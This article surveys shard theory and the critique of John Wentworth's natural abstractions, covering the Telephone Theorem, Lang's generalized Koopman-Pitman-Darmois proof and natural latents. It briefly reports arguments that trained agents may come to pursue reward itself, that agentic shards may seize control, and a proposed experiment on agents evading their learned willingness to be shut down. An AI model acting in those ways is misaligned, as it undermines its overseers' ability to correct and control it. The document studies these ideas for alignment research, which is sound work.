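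Lang could not derive an interesting prediction from this definition for a policy-gradient agent. The update rule already makes actions that precede reward more likely, and calling the result a shard only names it. As he puts it, "Definitions do not constitute theorems." The definition has more content for people, because nobody knows for certain that people learn this way.

The definition of a shard also leaves out some behavior that training reinforces. Suppose a robot spins around pointlessly, then picks up a toy and gets a reward. Training will probably strengthen the spin along with the grasp. The spin is then part of the agent, at least for a while, but by definition it belongs to no shard because it never helped the robot get the reward.

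Something similar happens in actor-critic methods, where a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. Training strengthens actions that lead to states where the critic predicts more reward. If the critic is wrong, those actions may never lead to reward. The commenter who defended graders considered this central to the theory because it suggests that agents learn to steer towards what they predict to be valuable rather than towards reward itself.

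Lang's tentative agreement with shard theory is mostly approval of it as a way of thinking. It pushes people to explain which computations training would strengthen and why. He believes he has seen at least one person's ideas about alignment improve greatly after reading Turner on reward. Turner has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

### Bids and bargains

The remaining claims predict more, but Lang thinks they are harder to test. One is that each shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, largely independently of other shards, and the network then turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose a thirsty child's juice shard adds 2 to "reach for the bottle" and a social shard adds 1 to "turn to the adult". With the standard softmax formula, the child reaches for the bottle 73% of the time. If the bottle is out of sight and the juice shard stays inactive,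 the figure falls to 27%.

Lang left this to research on how neural networks work internally. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), which he cites for the idea, contrasts it with the possibility that each reward slightly modifies one big circuit. It describes the evidence as mixed, and Chris Olah's work on image-recognition networks as closer to the single-circuit possibility.

In a more elaborate version, shards bid on whole plans, based on what the agent's model of the world predicts. Constantly changing plans would be bad for all the shards, so training would make the plans more consistent. Lang thinks this version may fit systems that plan with a learned model better than it fits simple policy-gradient agents.

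The most speculative claim comes from Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. Training would first reward the AI for approaching diamonds it can see. Much later, the AI would notice that its shards were working against each other, and the shards would bargain to divide up the future according to each one's chances of winning a fight. From then on the AI would maximise a single utility function, a consistent score for outcomes. Lang sees a resemblance to people who arrange their lives to suit different parts of themselves, but thinks the claim goes far beyond the evidence. The claim also reintroduces, at a later stage of training, the single-minded optimiser that shard theory was supposed to replace.

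### Chan's nine theses

Lawrence Chan had published a similar breakdown, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, in December 2022. Lang chose not to read it until he had finished his own. The two lists share much of the core, including context-dependent shards, shards that bid on plans and the claim that reward is not the target. Chan's list, reproduced in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), also contains bolder predictions: that more agentic shards will seize power, that trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values through the schedule of rewards, and that it is not a problem for alignment if an agent generalises to a different goal from the one the trainers rewarded.

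Lang recommended Chan's post even to people who knew Lang's own post, and listed what it added. Chan explains how agentic shards could take control by steering the agent away from situations that would reinforce other shards. Chan also stresses that shards care about things in the world more than about sensations, and that an agent's values depend on the path its training took. The post is more cautious about how the agent combines the bids, because Chan found no specific claim about this in shard theory. Lang's account, in which the agent adds up scores, was his own speculation, which he considered easier to falsify.

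Chan was the more sceptical of the two, with reservations about every thesis. He argued that as AIs train on more kinds of tasks, fewer substitutes for reward will match it on all of them, so training will increasingly favour agents that pursue reward itself. This argument seriously challenges Turner's slogan, but it depends on the agent discovering how to pursue reward during training.

### What became of the theory

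Turner later explained that he had got stuck and burned out before publishing more than the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew the ideas, and he felt he was failing to communicate his intuitions. Theoretical progress also seemed less important to him until he had confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards, so he turned to experiments.

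The main study, from March 2023, examined a neural network that solves mazes, and Turner regards it as evidence for shards. It supports the theory's more modest claim that one network can contain several context-dependent influences. Testing whether shards bargain with each other would require a far more capable system. LessWrong also lists a 2024 study by Alejandro Aristizabal of shard-like behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. Another listed item is an experiment that Lang proposed three days after his post, on agents that evade their own learned willingness to be shut down.

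The discussion that reproduced Chan's theses took place in March 2026. The person who started it thought shard theory was due for re-evaluation because models now write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act, though nobody in the discussion examined a chain of thought. One respondent answered that the theory describes current language models fairly well, since they are not maximisers and do not treat reward as their target. The respondent expected both facts to change by default as systems become more intelligent and reflective, and considered the theory's conclusions about alignment largely wrong. The person who started the discussion wondered whether a takeover by agentic shards would refute the theory or confirm it, since Chan lists such a takeover among the theses.

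## The critique of natural abstractions

Turner's plan to train an AI to care about diamonds assumes that the AI will have a concept of a diamond that roughly matches the human one. In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth asks when such an assumption is safe. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of the detail of a system and keeps what helps with prediction.

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant far away. His example is a rotating gear. From almost any small patch of the gear, an observer can work out how fast the whole gear is turning, using the average velocity of the patch's atoms and the patch's distance from the axis, but cannot work out how one particular atom on the far side is moving. Wentworth expects most human concepts to be summaries of this kind, and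 many kinds of mind to arrive at approximately the same concepts.

If Wentworth is right, alignment becomes easier. An AI would have simple internal representations of many things people care about, perhaps even of human values, and developers could look for the right concept and make it the AI's goal. He has other reasons for the work. Any theory of what it means to value something needs an account of things like apples and music, since nobody's values are about individual particles. A test for good abstractions could also help researchers define vague terms such as "agency", and help people who study the insides of neural networks work out what to look for.

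### Two hypotheses and their parts

Wentworth developed these ideas over many informal posts, where conjectures were easy to mistake for theorems. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) organised the ideas, proved what they could and criticised the rest. Erik Jenner wrote most of the post, which appeared in March 2023, and broke the ideas down into claims, much as Chan and Lang each did for shard theory. Lang, who came from information theory, proved the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem and wrote most of the mathematics. Lawrence Chan proved the Telephone Theorem and wrote most of the survey of related work. Wentworth had already sketched both proofs, and he checked the team's understanding of his views.

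They separate two hypotheses that people sometimes conflate. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that functions of redundant information describe those abstractions well. Information is redundant if an observer can recover it from many separate parts of a system. Both hypotheses rest on the mild assumption that the universe allows good summaries at all.

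| Subclaim | Illustration or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions | No mind tracks the thermal motion of every atom in a gear |
| 1b. These abstractions are roughly discrete | Minds track speed ω and temperature T, not arbitrary mixtures such as ω²T³ |
| 1c. General minds can learn all of them | Someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples |
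| 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Humans need not use every one |
| 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | The converse fails, since ω²T³ is redundant too |
| 2b. Resampling or "minimal latents" can define redundancy | Wentworth was less confident of this than of most of the others |
| 2c. Most information is not redundant | Otherwise 2a would rule out very little |
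| 2d. Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons | Information must pass through many noisy steps to reach distant places |

Someone can accept universality and still reject Wentworth's mathematics. The theorems, meanwhile, mostly concern the second hypothesis.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, a message passes along a line of people, each of whom hears only the person before. Mathematically this is a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Let

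fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ)

be the probabilities that a listener who hears Xₜ should give to each possible original message. This summary keeps everything in Xₜ that helps to predict X₀. The theorem's conclusion is that the summaries converge in probability to a limit f∞.

The proof uses the mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ), which measures how much Xₜ reveals about the original message X₀. It never increases along the chain and is bounded below by zero, so it levels off. Far enough along, Xₜ reveals almost nothing about X₀ that a later Xₜ₊ₖ does not also reveal, so the probabilities of X₀ given Xₜ and given Xₜ₊ₖ must nearly agree.

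Wentworth had summarised the result more boldly, saying that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve it. In the post's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the team explains why this is misleading. Suppose people pass on the result of a fair coin toss, and the chance of a mistake is 10% at the first step, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third and so on. Even infinitely far along, a listener has the right result about 89% of the time, although no two neighbours ever have exactly the same probabilities.

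The theorem also doesn't imply that the summary is small, although Wentworth had cited it to support that claim. If everyone in the line repeats a long message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the summary carries as much information as the message.

### Information that survives resampling

The Telephone Theorem requires a chain, and different chains through the same system can yield different summaries. Wentworth's later definition requires only a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ and their joint distribution. It is based on repeated resampling, where each step replaces the value of a randomly chosen variable with a new draw from its distribution given all the others. The amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞) between the original values X⁰ and the values X^∞ after endless resampling.

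Two particles are on a line, always on the same side of zero. Each side is equally likely, and their positions are otherwise random. If someone forgets one particle's position and draws a new one based on the other's, the new position will be on the same side. Repeating this for both particles erases their original positions but never changes the side, so the system has exactly one bit of redundant information.

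If a system consists of pairs of identical copies, all its information survives resampling one variable at a time, even though each piece is in only two places. A better definition would resample several variables at once, but that raises the problem of choosing how many in a principled way.

Wentworth's other definition uses the minimal latent, the smallest variable that, once known, makes X₁, …, Xₙ independent of one another. He argues that this latent also contains only redundant information. Knowing all the variables except Xᵢ also makes the system independent in this sense, so those variables must contain the minimal latent, and resampling Xᵢ does not change it. Chan and colleagues present a similar argument that the limits in the Telephone Theorem are functions of redundant information. Neither claim was proved, and it was unclear in what sense the resampling converges.

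### The theorem Lang proved

Even if an abstraction is simple, the details it leaves out could have a very complicated distribution. Wentworth hoped to rule this out with a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics.

The generalized theorem concerns n continuous variables X whose distribution depends on parameters Θ. It assumes that, given Θ, the distribution is a product of factors ψᵢ, each involving only the variables in some set Nᵢ. It also assumes a sufficient statistic G(X), a list of D numbers, with D much smaller than n, that contains everything the data reveal about Θ:

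P(Θ | X) = P(Θ | G(X))

It follows that, apart from a fairly small set E of exceptional factors, the distribution has a simple form:

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X_Nᵢ)) × h(X) × (the factors in E)

The sum runs over the factors that are not exceptions, h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When there are no exceptions, statisticians call this an exponential family. For example, if each Xᵢ is a normal variable with unknown mean θ and variance 1, the sum of the data is a sufficient statistic, and θ and the data appear together only in exp(θ × ΣXᵢ). Wentworth had treated Bayesian networks, and Lang's version also covers Markov random fields, whose connections have no direction. Some regularity conditions still needed clarifying.

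The theorem doesn't show that a short sufficient statistic exists. Wentworth wanted to connect it with abstractions by substituting X^∞ for the data, X⁰ for the parameters, and the redundant information for G. That requires the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the resampled variables to keep their sparse structure. He told the team that his proof of the second condition was wrong, and that he now thought the whole statement had an 80% chance of being false. This doesn't affect Lang's proof, but it made the proof's relevance to natural abstractions unclear.

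### The criticisms and Wentworth's replies

Chan and colleagues thought the agenda worth pursuing but did not accept Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down". Their first objection was that information theory ignores how minds encode information. A one-way permutation scrambles a message so that the scrambling is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled text and the original have maximal mutual information, yet someone with only the scrambled text cannot read the message. Two minds could therefore have "the same" abstraction in Wentworth's sense while neither could use the other's version. This undermines the main hope for alignment, which depends on people finding and recognising an AI's concepts. Wentworth totally agreed and said he had mainly been working on this problem for the past month.

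The definitions also depend on the choice of variables. The two particles have one bit of redundant information when described by their positions, but physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The separation doesn't indicate which side of zero the pair is on, so resampling the centre of mass can move the pair across zero, and the redundant bit disappears. Ordinary mutual information has the same problem. Two normal variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 share −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits, while their sum and difference share none.

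Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some ways of dividing the world into variables, because causes act locally. It would make no sense, on this view, to define variables that mix the states of five patches of space far from one another. Jenner objected that the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable even though it mixes all their positions, and that a series of overlapping local changes can add up to a global one. Locality probably excludes most strange descriptions, but Wentworth had no theorem showing that the remaining ones agree.

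A third problem is that the theorems concern infinite limits, while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. The gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information long before it reaches another galaxy. When the two variables in the correlated pair are resampled in turn, each step multiplies the remaining correlation with the starting values by 0.8. About 1% is left after 20 steps, and in the limit the redundant information is zero, even though the variables clearly have something in common. Wentworth agreed with this criticism as well, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

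The theorems also do not support several central claims: that different minds converge, that the redundant information divides into discrete concepts, and that it is low-dimensional. Wentworth had written that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was "now basically proven", but he conceded that he had been overexcited and that exact constraints need not be low-dimensional.

Finally, there were few experiments, although Wentworth had begun the theory in order to test the hypothesis. He had tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, which basically failed, and in an image-generating network, which he said worked quite well. He had published neither. The appendix proposes a test that resamples an image of a handwritten digit pixel by pixel to see whether the digit and the writing style stay the same. Wentworth loved the idea, but said he ran experiments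 only when they helped him find the right answers, and that formalising an idea too early could fix it in the wrong form. That is reasonable for an individual researcher, but it gives others little to check, and careful formalisation can catch errors like the one in the failed proof.

### Later assessments

Nate Soares published a review of Wentworth's research in the same month. He had independently formed a similar hope at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His model case was a box of gas, in which chaos eventually makes it impossible to predict a molecule's velocity better than the gas's energy allows. Even a superintelligence would face this limit unless it knew the starting conditions almost perfectly. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" were similar, but found that Wentworth's theorem about redundancy required infinitely many variables, while the world has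 finitely many windows. He also objected that the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois result assumes that a short summary exists, which is what most needs explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a major gap.

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, Jenner stood by the criticisms and was proud of the breakdown into claims. He regretted that the post had not made the main disagreement clearer, since Wentworth's writing was still far more optimistic than Jenner's own view. He also thought the post had been less useful than he had hoped, because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time.

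Another reviewer called for more learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, researchers need to know which ones a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation. This omission is serious because a summary may be ideal for prediction even if no practical training method can learn it, for instance if it is useful only once a thousand separate parts are in place.

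### How far natural latents answer the critics

From 2023, Wentworth worked with David Lorell on a new definition. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces it with two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but have different models of the world. Alice may explain a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a big neural network. The question is when Alice can be sure that her concepts correspond to something in Bob's model.

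Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent is a variable inside an agent's model, such as the bias of the die. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For the two particles, the side of zero is a natural latent. Either particle's position reveals it, and once it is known, neither position gives further information about the other.

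Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, redundancy makes it information that X₁ and X₂ share, and all such information must pass through Bob's latent. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could have. He could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from either one, as redundancy requires.

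The result also holds approximately for finite systems, which addresses much of the complaint about infinite limits. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch. The medians nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so two large batches work better than 2,000 separate flips.

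The choice of variables is still a problem, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. If the two parts are the centre of mass and the separation, the side of zero is no longer a natural latent. The size of the parts also matters, since a commenter on an earlier post about natural latents observed that a single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but a large enough chunk of the animal does.

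The new theorem also leaves open how minds encode abstractions. Alice's latent may be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice, as with the one-way permutation. Wentworth (2025) accepts in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that natural latents reveal much more about which information minds need to pass around than about how to represent it.

The support for universality is conditional. Some systems have no exact natural latent. For example, neither of the normal variables with correlation 0.8 exactly determines any feature of the other, so only a constant would be redundant, and a constant cannot explain their correlation. Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect minds to use them. A mind with limited capacity benefits from the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, and a mind that needs to be robust benefits from information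 available from several places. Wentworth and Lorell do not prove that training produces such minds.

Wentworth thinks the conditions can sometimes pick out separate concepts, such as the individual wires and transistors in a circuit, which makes some progress on discreteness. But the conditions don't limit how large a natural latent can be. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of an enormous file, the whole file is a natural latent.

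### Do different models learn the same things?

Universality is an empirical question. In 2023, Chan and colleagues judged the evidence from machine learning mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But an early study of convergence also found features that appeared in only one network, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In a 2023 study that Chan co-wrote, networks trained on algebraic tasks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of data.

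Wentworth and Lorell were much more confident in 2025, describing the evidence for convergence as ample. They point to human-interpretable features inside neural networks, to engineers' success in merging models, and to work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations. Merging is weak evidence if the models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because they may have inherited their representations from it. Networks might also resemble one another because they were trained on similar human-made data. None of these findings establishes that the shared features are natural latents.

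Wentworth now also wants to train different networks on data from the physical world and look for regularities in what they represent and how. He describes this work as wide open. One commenter on his plan doubted that it would reach the concepts that matter most for alignment, since ideas such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. Soares had similarly predicted that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. Finding that today's networks represent physical objects in similar ways would not settle that objection, because it concerns concepts that may depend on the mind as much as on the world.
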